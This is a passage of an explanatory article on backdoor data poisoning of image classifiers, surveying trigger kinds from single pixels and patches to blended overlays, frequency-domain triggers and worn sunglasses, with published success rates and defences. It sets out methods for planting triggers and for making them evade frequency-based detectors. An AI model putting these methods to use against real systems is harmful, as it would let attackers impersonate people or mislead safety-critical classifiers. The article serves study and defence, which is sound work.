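# Kinds of trigger in backdoor poisoning: from meaningless patches to sunglasses and narrowed eyes

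## How poisoned training data plants a trigger

A backdoor attack makes a machine-learning model return an answer the attacker chose in advance whenever an input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. On other inputs, the model works as its owner expects. The name comes from conventional software, where a backdoor is code that lets in anyone who knows a secret, such as a password. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) drew the parallel for face-recognition systems that control access to buildings, where a stranger who wears the right accessory passes for an employee.

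Most research on backdoors concerns image classifiers, which take a picture and return one label from a fixed list. A training algorithm adjusts a large set of internal numbers, the parameters, until the model's answers fit a collection of labelled examples. Developers often cannot be sure where those examples came from. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes bots that gather whatever strangers have put on the web. Anyone who can slip examples into the collection can influence what the model learns. Researchers call the abuse of that influence data poisoning. A backdoor leaves the model's ordinary performance intact, whereas older poisoning attacks mostly tried to make the model worse at its job, which a developer will notice on the first test.

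### One attack from start to finish

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, carried out the basic attack on MNIST, a standard set of small grey images of handwritten digits. Their simplest trigger was one bright pixel in the bottom right corner. They checked that this corner is dark in every clean image, so that none would set off the backdoor by accident. They then picked a target label, which the model should give to images with the trigger. In one run, the model was supposed to label a 1 with the bright pixel as a 5.

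They then copied some of the training images, brightened the corner pixel in each copy, gave the copies the wrong label and added them to the originals. They trained a standard network on the mixture without changing its design, although in some runs they had to adjust the training settings to bring the error down. After that, an attacker only has to brighten that pixel in a new image and show it to the network.

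Gu and colleagues tried all 90 pairings of a true digit with a wrong one. Error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points over a network trained on unpoisoned data, and in some pairings it fell slightly, so a developer who tested only on clean digits would see nothing wrong. On digits with the bright pixel, the network failed to give the attacker's answer at most 0.09% of the time. In another version, the trigger raised every digit's label by one, so that a 3 was read as a 4, and the average failure rate was only 0.56%. A single trigger can therefore cause a different error for each digit, though the usual attack has one target label for every input.

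The same method worked on road signs. The trigger was a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note, and the poisoned network classified 90.3% of stop signs marked with it as speed-limit signs. When the researchers stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

### What the attacker controls

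Gu and colleagues assumed that the attacker was a dishonest company paid to train a customer's network. The company could alter the data, the training settings or the finished parameters, as long as the network passed the customer's accuracy test. Chen and colleagues assumed a much weaker attacker, such as a dishonest member of a data-collection team. This attacker could only add a small number of examples to the training set, without seeing the rest of the data or knowing the network's design.

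Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Learning*, order such situations by whether the victim takes a dataset, a training service or a finished model from a third party. Each step gives the attacker more control and the defender less. Someone who downloads a dataset can still inspect it and decide how to train on it, while someone who queries another party's model can do little more than alter the inputs first. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) similarly distinguishes between poisoning the data alone, interfering with the training process as well, and editing the model directly. The choice of trigger matters most for an attacker who can only poison data, since such an attacker controls little besides the trigger, the label and the number of poisoned examples.

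### The training objective

Suppose the training set has N examples. The clean ones, in the set D_c, are pairs of an image x and its label y. The poisoned ones, in D_p, are pairs of an image x′ that contains the trigger and the target label t. Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make this average as small as possible:

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{(x,y)\in D_c}\ell\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\sum_{(x',t)\in D_p}\ell\big(f_\theta(x'),t\big)\right]$$

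Here f_θ(x) is the model's output for the image x, and the loss ℓ grows as the model gives less probability to the image's label in the training set. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021) treats the two sums as a clean task and a backdoor task, which the model learns simultaneously in standard training. The model learns the backdoor task, which the developer did not intend, because the training algorithm cannot distinguish poisoned pairs from clean ones and weights all pairs equally.

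Dividing the total loss by the number of clean examples instead of N does not move the minimum. The objective then becomes the average clean loss plus λ times the average poisoned loss, where λ is the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones. For 100 poisoned and 9,900 clean examples, λ is about 0.01. The survey by Li and colleagues derives *BadNets*, the attack of Gu and colleagues, by putting this weight into a more general formula. That formula also has a term for how easily someone could spot the poison, which is zero in *BadNets*, where the attacker makes no effort to hide the patch.

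The poisoned sum can still plant the trigger with a weight of only one hundredth. If the trigger never occurs in clean images, one set of parameters can make both sums small, by having the model answer normally when the trigger is absent and answer t when it is present. If many clean images contained the trigger under their own correct labels, reducing one sum would tend to increase the other, and the clean sum has a hundred times the weight. This is why it was worth checking that the corner of every digit was dark.

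### Three measures and their loose ends

The poisoning rate is the poisoned share of the training data. If 100 images in a training set of 10,000 are poisoned, the rate is 1%. *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (2022) instead divides the number of poisoned examples by the number of clean ones, which gives 1.01%. The difference is trivial here, but if 5,000 of the images were poisoned, the first definition would give 50% and the second 100%.

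A more serious confusion arises when the poisoning rate is given as a share of one class instead of the whole training set. If a set of 10,000 images contains 100 poisoned ones, all in a class of 1,000, then 1% of the set is poisoned but 10% of the class. Chen and colleagues reached a success rate above 90% with about 50 poisoned faces among some 600,000, less than 0.01% of the set. But those photographs belong to 1,283 people, fewer than 500 each on average, so for a target person with an average number of pictures, the poison would make up roughly a tenth of the images labeled with that name.

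Clean accuracy is the share of test images without the trigger that the model labels correctly. If it gets 940 out of 1,000 right, clean accuracy is 94%. The attack success rate is the share of test images that the model assigns to the target label after the tester adds the trigger. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, in *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks*, count only images from outside the target class. With 100 test images per class, that leaves 900, and if 855 of them go to the target label, the success rate is 95%. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, write the formula over all test images. By that formula, a model with no backdoor would score close to 10%, because it would correctly recognise the 100 images that belong to the target class.

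Chen and colleagues also required the model to give a prediction a probability above 0.85 before they counted it as a success. They separately measured how often a wrong trigger, such as a different pair of glasses, activated the backdoor, which ideally never happens. Because papers define success differently, their success rates are only roughly comparable, even apart from differences in datasets and networks.

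### Wrong labels and right ones

In the digit attack, someone looking through the training set could find a 1 labelled as a 5. Using wrong labels like this is called dirty-label poisoning, and Turner and colleagues found that a crude check exposes it. They poisoned 100 images, trained a separate classifier on 1,024 trusted examples, and used it to rank the training set by how implausible each label looked. The 300 most implausible, which a person could look through in a few minutes, included more than 20 of the poisoned images, plainly mislabelled.

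In clean-label poisoning, the labels look correct. Turner and colleagues found that simply adding the trigger to images that already belong to the target class mostly failed. Even with a quarter of the target class carrying the trigger, the attack success rate passed 50% for only one of ten classes. A model that has learned what frogs look like already has a low loss on a picture of a frog labelled "frog", with or without the trigger, so training does little to make the model rely on the trigger. To fix this, they distorted the poisoned images slightly so that the ordinary features were harder to learn from but the label was still believable.

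### Backdoors and adversarial examples

People new to the field often confuse backdoors with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered by a small, calculated amount so that a model trained without tampering gets them wrong. The effect at test time can look identical, but the weakness has a different source. According to *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018), a backdoor attack moves a model's boundaries between classes during training, while an adversarial example exploits the boundaries as they are.

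The maker of an adversarial example usually has to compute the alteration for a given model, and often for a given image, which may take many queries. A backdoor attacker chooses the trigger before the model is trained. According to Goldblum and colleagues, the same trigger then works on any input and on any model trained on the poisoned data. For example, earlier researchers had fooled face recognition with glasses by designing a special pattern for each wearer, but the backdoor planted by Chen and colleagues needed only an ordinary pair that any accomplice could put on.

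Working on many inputs does not perfectly distinguish backdoor triggers from adversarial examples. Universal perturbations, which are single alterations that fool a clean model on many images, and adversarial patches, which do the same from a small printed area, need no poisoned data. Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue that a backdoor with a pixel pattern is strictly weaker than an adversarial example, since its user must both poison the training and edit the input. This seems right about what is possible but less so about what is convenient, because the optimisation behind an adversarial example often takes too long for use on the spot, as Li and colleagues point out in their survey. The objection also does not apply when the trigger is already part of the scene, since the attacker need not edit the input. Bagdasaryan and colleagues imagine an attacker who wants cars to read a certain advertisement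 as a stop sign. A backdoor would let the attacker do this without defacing hundreds of billboards.

### Four questions for sorting triggers

Published taxonomies tend to mix several distinctions. Abbasi and colleagues divide triggers into patches, blended patterns, semantic features and transformations of the whole image, but discuss eyeglass frames as both a patch and a semantic feature. Both descriptions are fair, because "patch" refers to how much of the image changes and "semantic" to what the change means, so it is easier to treat these as separate questions.

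- How much of the input changes? A sparse trigger alters a few pixels or a small region.
- Does the change mean anything to a person, given the task? A semantic trigger is something one would name when describing the picture. A semantically irrelevant trigger is not.
- Did someone edit it into the image, or was it in front of the camera? A physical trigger was there when the picture was taken.
- Is it the same in every poisoned example?

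| Trigger | Extent | Meaning | Origin | Same every time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White square in a corner | A few pixels | None | Edited in | Yes, pixel for pixel |
| Faint overlay of a cartoon | The whole image, slightly | None for the task | Edited in | Yes, though what shows through differs |
| Sunglasses | Part of the face | An accessory | Either | Nearly, if pasted; if worn, the pixels vary with angle and light |
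| Narrowed eyes | A small part of the face | An expression | Either | No, it depends on the face |
| Green car | The body of the car | A property of the object | In the scene | No, shade, shape and viewpoint vary |

These properties combine freely. The Post-it note on the stop sign was a physical trigger with no meaning. Sunglasses can be a semantic trigger that is entirely digital. *Color Matters* (2026) describes an image-editing model that adds them to portraits on instruction. Edited triggers can also vary from image to image. In *FIDA* (2026), a program fits glasses, beards, red lips and thickened eyebrows to 68 landmarks on each face. If the trigger is a green car, the attacker may not need to edit any images and can just relabel photographs that already show one.

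The scheme leaves out location. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) describes a trigger by its size, location and content, and location matters a good deal for faces.

### Two meanings of "low-frequency"

"Low-frequency" can describe a trigger in two unrelated ways. In one sense, it means that few or no clean examples contain the trigger. A bright corner pixel is low-frequency in MNIST because no clean digit has one, and a green car would be low-frequency in a collection where most cars are grey. "Rare feature" is a clearer name for this sense. A good trigger can be rare among clean examples and still appear in every poisoned one.

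The other sense comes from signal processing and applies to a single image. Any image can be written as a sum of wave patterns, some slow and others rapid. Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021) used this decomposition in *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* to compare clean images with triggered ones. Brightness and colour mostly change gradually in natural images, so the slow waves dominate, and the strength of the others falls roughly with the square of their frequency. A small square with hard edges needs many rapid waves. So does a faint overlay of one photograph on another, because neighbouring pixels no longer vary together as they do in a single scene. A trigger of low spatial frequency would be smooth, such as a gentle brightening from left to right.

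A white square in the corner is a rare feature with a high spatial frequency. A clear blue sky has a low spatial frequency and is common in most photo collections. A gentle brightening also has a low spatial frequency, but it is rare if only the poisoned images have it.

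## Triggers without meaning: pixels, patches and image-wide patterns

The bright corner pixel and the yellow square of Gu and colleagues mean nothing to a person reading a digit or a road sign. Other marks worked at least as well. The researchers also used a small pattern of several bright pixels in the same corner of the digits, and pictures of a bomb and a flower, each about as large as the yellow square, on the road signs. A person can name a bomb or a flower, but both are as irrelevant as the square to what a road sign means. The network classified 94.2% of stop signs with the bomb and 93.7% of those with the flower as speed-limit signs, slightly more than with the square.

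The researchers started from 8,612 photographs of American signs in three classes: stop, speed-limit and warning. A program scaled the trigger in proportion to each sign and pasted it onto copies of the photographs. Average accuracy on clean signs was 90.0% without poisoning and between 87.1% and 90.2% with it, but the loss was uneven across classes. With the bomb as trigger, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, and a customer who checked each class separately might well have noticed.

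On the digits, the attack still worked when triggered images made up only 10% of the whole training set. A larger share made the trigger more reliable but caused more errors on clean digits. Even 10% is high by later standards, and a similar patch can work at 1%.

Gu and colleagues also looked for the parts of the networks that detected the trigger. In the digit networks, some filters in the first layer (small grids of weights that slide over the image and react to one local pattern) seemed to detect only the trigger. The sign networks had no such filters, perhaps because signs and their stickers appear at many sizes and angles, but three groups of neurons in a later layer became active only when the sticker was present. These neurons were still there after the researchers retrained the final layers on Swedish signs, as a customer might. The retrained network classified 74.9% of clean Swedish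 signs correctly, but only 61.6% of those with the sticker. When the researchers multiplied the weights feeding those neurons by 20 before retraining, accuracy was 68.3% on clean signs and 45.1% on signs with the sticker.

### A formula for patches

Tao, Wang and colleagues, in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, describe the stamping of a patch with a formula that covers most of the triggers in this family:

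$$x'=(1-m)\odot x+m\odot p$$

Here x is the original image and p is a pattern of the same size. The mask m holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The original pixel stays where m is 0, the pattern replaces it where m is 1, and values in between mix the two.

The sparsity of a trigger is the number of non-zero entries in m, so a low number means a sparse trigger. The bright pixel on a digit has a sparsity of 1 out of 784, and a three-by-three-pixel checkerboard on a 32-by-32 photograph has a sparsity of 9 out of 1,024. Even a faint cartoon laid over the whole photograph is not sparse, because every entry of m is above zero.

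### Stickers that poison nothing

A yellow square also causes some errors in an unpoisoned network. When Gu and colleagues put it on signs, their clean network's average accuracy fell from 90.0% to 82.0%. But with this square, an attacker cannot choose which wrong answer the clean network gives. To get a particular answer, the attacker has to design the sticker to produce it.

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, did this with a few black and white stickers on a real stop sign, which a classifier then read as a 45 mph speed-limit sign. Papers on backdoors often cite these stickers as an example of a sparse, meaningless change, but the attack poisons nothing. The classifier learned from clean data, and the attackers computed the stickers afterwards. They looked for the change δ that minimises

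$$\lambda\,\lVert M\cdot\delta\rVert_p+\mathrm{NPS}+\mathbb{E}_{x_i}\,J\big(f_\theta(x_i+T_i(M\cdot\delta)),\,y^*\big)$$

The first term keeps the change small, and NPS penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. The last term is the classifier's loss J for the attacker's chosen label y\*, averaged over images x_i of the sign taken at various distances and angles and in different light. The mask M confines the change to a few areas of the sign, and T_i moves and turns the stickers to match the sign in each image. To place the stickers, the researchers first let the change spread over the whole sign, with a penalty that favours altering few pixels, and then put the mask where the changes were concentrated.

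Here the parameters θ stay fixed and only the sticker changes, the reverse of training on poisoned data.

In a stationary test, the stickers worked at all 15 combinations of distance and angle, from 5 to 40 feet. From a car moving at up to 20 mph, they worked in 84.8% of the sampled video frames. But the classifier's confidence was often low, with a probability between 0.37 and 0.79 for its wrong answer in the stationary test. The researchers had also cropped each image by hand so that the sign always filled it the same way. With rougher crops, the success rate fell to about 70%. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) cites a test by another group in which the stickers did not fool object detectors, which must first find the sign in the scene. Eykholt and colleagues reported soon afterwards that an improved version of their method did fool a detector. A planted trigger had already worked on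 a detector, the poisoned sign network of Gu and colleagues.

Eykholt and colleagues designed their stickers for one kind of sign, but the round patch that Brown, Mané and colleagues describe in *Adversarial Patch* (2017) works in almost any scene. They optimised the patch to maximise the average probability of the chosen class over many photographs, pasting it in at random places, sizes and angles. In their best-known demonstration, a network classified a tabletop with a banana as "banana" with 97% confidence. With a printed patch on the table, it classified the scene as "toaster" with 99% confidence. A picture of an actual toaster worked much less well. The researchers' explanation is that a classifier has to give one label to a scene with several things in it, so it learns to go by the most conspicuous one, and the patch is more conspicuous to the network than any real object.

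The patch has to be fairly large because the same one must work on every image and in every position. A patch that the researchers designed on four networks also worked on a fifth that they had not used. The patch had some effect on a commercial phone app, but only when it filled a significant part of the picture.

### Printed glasses

The third well-known example looks even more like a backdoor. In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues printed patterns onto eyeglass frames so that a face-recognition system would mistake the wearer for someone else. They explicitly rule out poisoning by assuming that the attacker acts only after the system has been trained. The frames cover about 6.5% of the image, and a pair cost about 22 cents to print. They optimised each pattern over a set of photographs of its wearer, penalising abrupt colour changes and unprintable colours.

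Results varied from person to person. One researcher passed for the actress Milla Jovovich in 87.87% of his images, and another passed for a male colleague in 88% of hers. A third passed for the actor Clive Owen in only 16.13%. Escaping recognition was easier than impersonating a chosen person. With one exception, wearers escaped it in at least 97% of their images.

The exception was the third researcher, who could not escape recognition by one of the networks at all until he wore larger frames, and even then succeeded in only 80% of his images. He was the only person who wore glasses in the photographs used to train that network. The researchers conjecture that the network had learned to associate glasses with him, so another pair made him easier to recognise. If that is right, ordinary glasses had accidentally become something like a trigger, with his name as the target label.

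### What training buys the attacker

*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) points out that an attacker who has planted a pixel pattern or a physical trigger still has to put it into the image or the scene during the attack. The same is true of an optimised patch, but poisoning also lets the attacker choose what the pattern looks like. An optimised patch has to exploit whatever the network already responds to. Its designer can disguise it to some extent, as Brown and colleagues did with a tie-dye pattern and a peace sign, but cannot decide that a flower should make the network answer "speed limit". Poisoned training makes such an arbitrary link possible, and the trigger can then be tiny. Brown and colleagues mention an attack that fools clean networks on most small photographs by changing one pixel, but that attacker picks a new pixel for each image and accepts any wrong answer.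 Gu and colleagues, by contrast, used the same bright corner pixel on every digit, and it almost always produced the attacker's chosen answer.

### Triggers found in clean models

Tao and colleagues searched for triggers in 56 models downloaded from the internet, most of them image classifiers and all trained normally on clean data. They found 315 triggers, with at least one in every model. In VGG16, a well-known classifier, a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels, less than 1% of the image, made the model assign 93.82% of 50,000 test photographs to a single wrong class. For comparison, they show a deliberately planted trigger of about 48 by 48 pixels.

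Tao and colleagues call these weaknesses "natural backdoors". Other researchers use the same phrase for backdoors planted with everyday objects, so "triggers found in clean models" is less ambiguous. Tao and colleagues searched clean models for counterparts to 20 kinds of published backdoor attack and found them for most. They attribute the weaknesses mainly to the make-up of the datasets, and partly to network design and training methods.

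A trigger of this kind is hard to distinguish sharply from the patch of Brown and colleagues. Both are optimised against a finished, unpoisoned model, and both work on many images. The VGG16 patch has a fixed mask and so a fixed place in the image, while Brown and colleagues needed a patch that worked anywhere. The fixed place may help explain how the VGG16 patch can be so small. Tao and colleagues note that such triggers resemble universal perturbations.

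These weaknesses complicate the search for planted triggers. An auditor who finds a small patch that sends most images to one label has found a weakness someone could exploit, but not proof that anyone poisoned the data. Tao and colleagues report that scanners designed for planted backdoors found at most 65 of the 315, so a clean scan gives little assurance that a model is free of such weaknesses.

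### Few pixels and faint ones

A white patch is sparse but easy to see. A faint overlay is harder to see but covers everything. Gao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attack with Sparse and Invisible Trigger*, set out to build a trigger with both advantages, and stated each as a limit on the change t that the trigger makes to an image:

$$\lVert t\rVert_0\le k,\qquad \lVert t\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

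The first expression is the number of pixels the attacker changes, which may be at most k. The second is the largest change to any single pixel, which may be at most ε. For the 32 by 32 pixel photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard set with ten classes of animals and vehicles, k was 100 and ε was 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

The limits conflict because a trigger of few pixels normally compensates by changing them drastically, and a faint trigger normally compensates by changing many pixels. The table gives Gao and colleagues' results for two common network designs, ResNet and VGG, on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the whole training set poisoned. It expresses the largest change as a fraction of the full brightness range.

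| Trigger | Pixels changed (of 1,024) | Largest change | Success, ResNet | Success, VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard, 3 by 3 | 9 | 0.81 | 100% | 100% |
| Cartoon overlay at 20% | 1,020 | 0.19 | 98.2% | 98.3% |
| Universal perturbation | 1,020 | 0.03 | 85.5% | 69.1% |
| Warping | 1,016 | 0.19 | 47.9% | 7.5% |
| Random noise within both limits | 100 | 0.03 | 2.9% | 1.5% |
| Optimised strength, position not optimised | 100 | 0.03 | 88.5% | 66.4% |
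| Optimised strength and position | 100 | 0.03 | 97.6% | 91.2% |

Multiplying the number of pixels a trigger changes by the largest change to any one pixel gives a rough ceiling on how much it alters the image. The ceiling is about 7 for the checkerboard, nearly 200 for the overlay and 3 for the sparse, faint triggers. Random noise with a ceiling of 3 is practically useless as a trigger. However, a higher ceiling does not always make a trigger more effective. The checkerboard works better than the universal perturbation, whose ceiling is about 30.

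Gao and colleagues made triggers with few pixels more effective by optimising both the pixels' positions and their values. Training a network on poisoned data to test each candidate trigger would take far too long, so they trained one clean network and used it as a stand-in. Their program finds the 100 pixels that would most strongly push the stand-in towards the target label, adjusts their values within the limit, and chooses the pixels again every few steps. Position matters more in larger images. On face photographs of 128 by 128 pixels, with 1,600 pixels allowed, the attack's success rate on ResNet rose from 27.8% when only the values were optimised to 96.2% when the positions were optimised too.

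People could hardly spot the altered images. In a survey, 20 participants tried to pick the altered image out of five and were right 23% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

The chosen pixels tend to lie where the target object would be, for example along the fuselage and wings when the target label is "airplane". Such a trigger means nothing to a person, but it is not an arbitrary mark like the checkerboard. It starts from something the clean network already associates with the target label, and poisoning then strengthens that association. In this respect it resembles the optimised patch.

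The other catch is that printing would probably erase a trigger that changes each pixel by at most 8. When Sharif and colleagues printed their patterns and scanned them again, the average error per pixel was 22.9 steps on the same scale of 0 to 255. Gao and colleagues value sparsity partly because an attacker can turn a sparse trigger into a sticker, but triggers that are both sparse and invisible look much less useful as stickers on objects than for editing image files.

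### Patterns that cover the whole image

The overlay in the table is the 2017 attack by Chen and colleagues, with the cartoon character Hello Kitty as the pattern. Every entry of m in the mask formula is 0.2, so a pixel with a brightness of 0.5 becomes 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 where the cartoon is white. The overlay is about as reliable as the patch. Gao and colleagues count it among the invisible triggers, but "faint" would be more accurate, since its largest change is nearly twice the limit they use elsewhere to mark a change as too big.

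Warping does not fit the formula, because there is no pattern p to mix in. A warping attack bends the image slightly, so that each pixel takes its colour from a nearby point in the original. Every poisoned image gets the same set of small displacements, but the resulting pixel changes depend on the picture. In a patch of plain sky, the warp alters almost nothing. This may partly explain why warping did so badly in the table, although the experiment does not test that explanation, and warping may do better at higher poisoning rates.

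Tao and colleagues describe several other image-wide triggers:

- a pattern of regular stripes, made by adding a wave to the brightness
- a faint second picture that looks like a reflection in glass
- a photo filter of the kind found in phone apps, which turns the image greyish
- a sunrise tint, which a neural network adds to each picture in a slightly different way.

Colour shifts like the last two are borderline members of this family. People might describe a photograph as greyish or sunlit, so they can name the trigger. But it has nothing to do with whether the picture shows a cat or a lorry, and most viewers would attribute it to the camera or the weather.

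An image-wide trigger is hard to use through a camera, because an attacker can't stick an overlay or a warp onto a physical object like a stop sign. It suits systems that receive image files, such as those that sort uploaded photographs.

### Traces in the frequency spectrum

Many triggers that people don't notice show up clearly in an image's frequency spectrum, which separates gradual changes across the image from rapid ones. Zeng and colleagues examined the spectra of eight triggers, including the white square, the cartoon overlay and two optimised to be hard to see. All eight added strong high-frequency components that clean photographs lack.

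There are two other causes besides the hard edges of a patch and the mismatched pictures in an overlay. Some optimised perturbations are themselves rapidly varying patterns. For triggers made by an image-generating network, such as an artificial smile, Zeng and colleagues identify upsampling as the cause. This is the step in which the network enlarges a coarse image into a fine one.

They then trained a detector on the wave decompositions of clean images and of images they had altered with random rectangles, noise, shadows and faint overlays. None of the actual triggers was in its training data. On three datasets, it caught 98.5% of triggered images on average. On CIFAR-10, it caught 90.5% of the white squares, while a similar detector that used ordinary pixels caught only 1.4%. The training alterations closely resembled the attacks, since random white rectangles are similar to a white square,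 yet the white square was still the trigger the frequency detector missed most often.

The 98.5% figure also leaves out false alarms, which can be calculated from the published accuracy because half of the test images were clean. The detector wrongly flagged about 2.3% of clean images on CIFAR-10 and about 12% on a set of German road signs. If 1% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images were poisoned, the detector would catch nearly all 500 of them but also throw out more than 1,100 clean images. A developer with plenty of data can probably accept that loss.

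Changing the dataset causes more trouble. A detector trained on CIFAR-10 and applied to the German signs still caught nearly all the triggers, but it also flagged roughly 63% of the clean signs, which made it unusable without further training. Training it on 100 clean signs and 100 altered ones raised its overall accuracy from about 68% to about 91% for most triggers, but its detection rate for the cartoon overlay fell from 96% to 46%.

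*FIDA* also criticises patches, because they leave statistical anomalies that automatic tools can find, which is a problem for the attacker. Zeng and colleagues showed that triggers need not leave such traces by designing smooth ones. The obvious method, filtering the high frequencies out of an ordinary pattern, produced triggers that succeeded only 75.5% of the time on CIFAR-10 and reduced accuracy on clean images from 85.5% to 76.3%. So they computed a trigger instead. Starting from a blank, their program goes through the images one by one, finds the change that would push a trained network towards the target label, filters out that change's high frequencies and adds the rest to the trigger. It also switches the target label to whichever wrong label the growing trigger most often produces, so the attacker loses some control over the target.

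With 10% of the training set poisoned, the computed trigger succeeded 97.25% of the time, and accuracy on clean images was 84.5%. The trigger left no visible trace among the high frequencies. Defences that assume a local patch also work poorly against it, including TABOR, a method by Guo and colleagues for reconstructing the trigger from the model. Abbasi and colleagues describe later attacks that build triggers directly in the frequency domain by adding a little energy to selected bands, which spreads it thinly over the whole image.

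After a little more training on images with the smooth trigger, the detector was about 82% accurate on that trigger and caught 89% of other filtered patterns that it had not seen. Screening incoming images with it cut the smooth attack's success rate to just under 20%. Zeng and colleagues did not include warps or colour filters among their eight triggers, and a gentle tint would presumably add few rapid waves.

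### Correct labels and absent triggers

Most of these attacks put a wrong label on every poisoned image. If the labels are correct, the attacker has to poison more images, because the model can learn the ordinary features of the target class instead of the trigger. Turner and colleagues put the trigger on a quarter of one class in CIFAR-10, which is 2.5% of the whole training set, and their plain clean-label attack still mostly failed. With wrong labels, Gao and colleagues needed only 1% for a success rate of 100%.

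Turner and colleagues tried two ways of distorting the poisoned images to make the trigger more effective. One uses an image-generating network to shift the picture slightly towards another class. The other adds a small adversarial perturbation, computed on a separate model, which makes the object hard for a network to recognise but not for a person. In both cases, the attacker adds the trigger after distorting the image.

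An attacker can also strengthen the trigger. Gao and colleagues describe a clean-label attack by Zhao and colleagues whose trigger is a universal perturbation, optimised to push even a clean network towards the target label. Such a trigger can compete with the ordinary features, but the attacker can no longer choose an arbitrary mark.

*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, by Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, describes an attack that keeps the trigger out of the training data. Suppose the attacker wants a network to classify a dog with a certain patch as an airplane. The attacker changes a photograph of an airplane very slightly, until the network's internal description of it resembles that of a dog with the patch. The picture still looks like an airplane and is labeled "airplane". When a developer trains a new final layer on many such pictures, the layer learns to classify this kind of internal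 description as an airplane. The attacker reveals the patch only when using it on the trained network.

Someone who looks through that training set will find no wrong labels and no patch. The poisoned images must still have something in common for training to pick up, but the similarity is in one particular network's internal descriptions of them rather than in any visible mark. The attacker must therefore know that network, which is realistic when the developer builds on a public model.

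## Sunglasses and other worn objects

To get past a camera at a door, an attacker needs a physical trigger, and for face recognition the natural choice is something people wear. Chen and colleagues tried ordinary glasses in 2017, using their collection of about 600,000 faces. They call the secret that opens the backdoor a key, and their first key was simpler than glasses.

### One photograph or one pair of glasses

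The simplest key is a single photograph, such as a picture of the attacker. The researchers made five copies of one, changed every colour value by a random amount of at most 5 steps on the scale of 0 to 255, and labelled all five with the target person's name. In all ten trials, the trained network identified the original photograph and 20 new noisy copies as the target. Five poisoned images were enough, probably because the network had so little to learn. But every test image was nearly identical to the poisoned ones, so the result doesn't show that the network would identify the attacker as the target in a photograph taken on another day.

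A pattern key is something an attacker can add to any face, such as the cartoon overlay in the last section. The pattern can be much fainter in the training data than when the attack is used. With the cartoon at 2% strength in 115 training images and 20% in the test images, the attack succeeded 83.0% of the time.

Chen and colleagues also tested accessories as triggers because people can wear them, unlike overlays. They digitally added glasses to 57 faces from outside the training set and labelled all 57 with the target's name. With medium-sized glasses, the attack success rate was about 90% for both purple sunglasses and black-framed reading glasses. Accuracy on clean images stayed between 97.5% and 98%, compared with 97.83% without poisoning.

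They then combined pasting with blending. In the training images, m was 0.2 on the glasses and 0 elsewhere, which made the glasses hard to notice. At test time m was 1 on the glasses, as if someone were really wearing them. Fifty-seven examples with medium or large purple sunglasses gave an attack success rate above 90%. The same number with large reading glasses gave 7.25%, and 115 examples with medium reading glasses gave 22.13%. The reading glasses needed about ten times as many examples as the sunglasses to work as well, though 577 were enough for every pair tested.

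The researchers suggest that sunglasses work better because they cover more of the area around the eyes, so each poisoned image changes more and the network can more easily connect the change with the target label. Reading glasses did about as well when they were opaque, which fits this explanation. A thin frame at a fifth of full opacity changes few pixels, and only slightly. However, the experiment does not isolate the effect of area, because one pair was purple and the other black, and colour can matter too.

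### Real glasses on five friends

The physical test used a pair of black sunglasses and a pair of red-framed reading glasses. Five friends posed in each pair at five angles, which gave 50 photographs. To test one person in one pair, the researchers poisoned the training set with the 20 photographs of the other four wearing that pair, plus up to 180 faces with the glasses blended in. The training set therefore contained no photographs of the person being tested.

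With sunglasses, two of the five people passed for the target in all their photographs after 40 poisoned examples (20 real photographs and 20 edited ones). The other three still failed in some photographs even with 200 examples. Reading glasses again did worse, although after 80 examples everyone succeeded in at least one photograph out of five. Some successful photographs were taken from extreme angles and showed little more than the side of the glasses.

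These percentages are coarse, because each person had only five test photographs and a single one moves the success rate by 20 points. The same caution applies to a comparison with a second network, in which the earlier layers were trained on clean faces and only the last layer on the poisoned data. With pasted sunglasses, the attack needed 230 poisoned examples to pass 90% success on this network, compared with 57 on the first. But with one friend wearing real reading glasses, it succeeded in every photograph after only 20 examples, while 200 had not been enough on the first network. Training most of a network on clean data apparently does not reliably protect it against worn glasses.

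### Seven objects on ten faces

Emily Wenger and colleagues at the University of Chicago ran a much larger test in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*. Ten volunteers posed indoors and outdoors for 3,205 photographs. They wore no trigger in 535 of them and one of seven triggers in the other 2,670. The triggers were sunglasses, a bandana, coloured dot stickers, white tape, clip-on earrings and two temporary face tattoos.

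The researchers took three networks that could already recognise faces and retrained their last two layers to tell the ten volunteers apart. They poisoned the data by assigning the target's name to photographs of people wearing the object. For each object, they repeated the attack with every volunteer as the target and averaged the results. The table gives success rates when poisoned photographs made up 25% of the whole training set. Its last column is for an attacker who could tamper with the photographs of only 10 people out of 75.

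| Object | VGG16 | DenseNet | ResNet50 | Lowest clean accuracy of the three | VGG16, 10 of 75 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 100% | 94% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Bandana | 98% | 98% | 99% | 94% | 98% |
| Tattoo, filled in | 99% | 95% | 99% | 90% | 99% |
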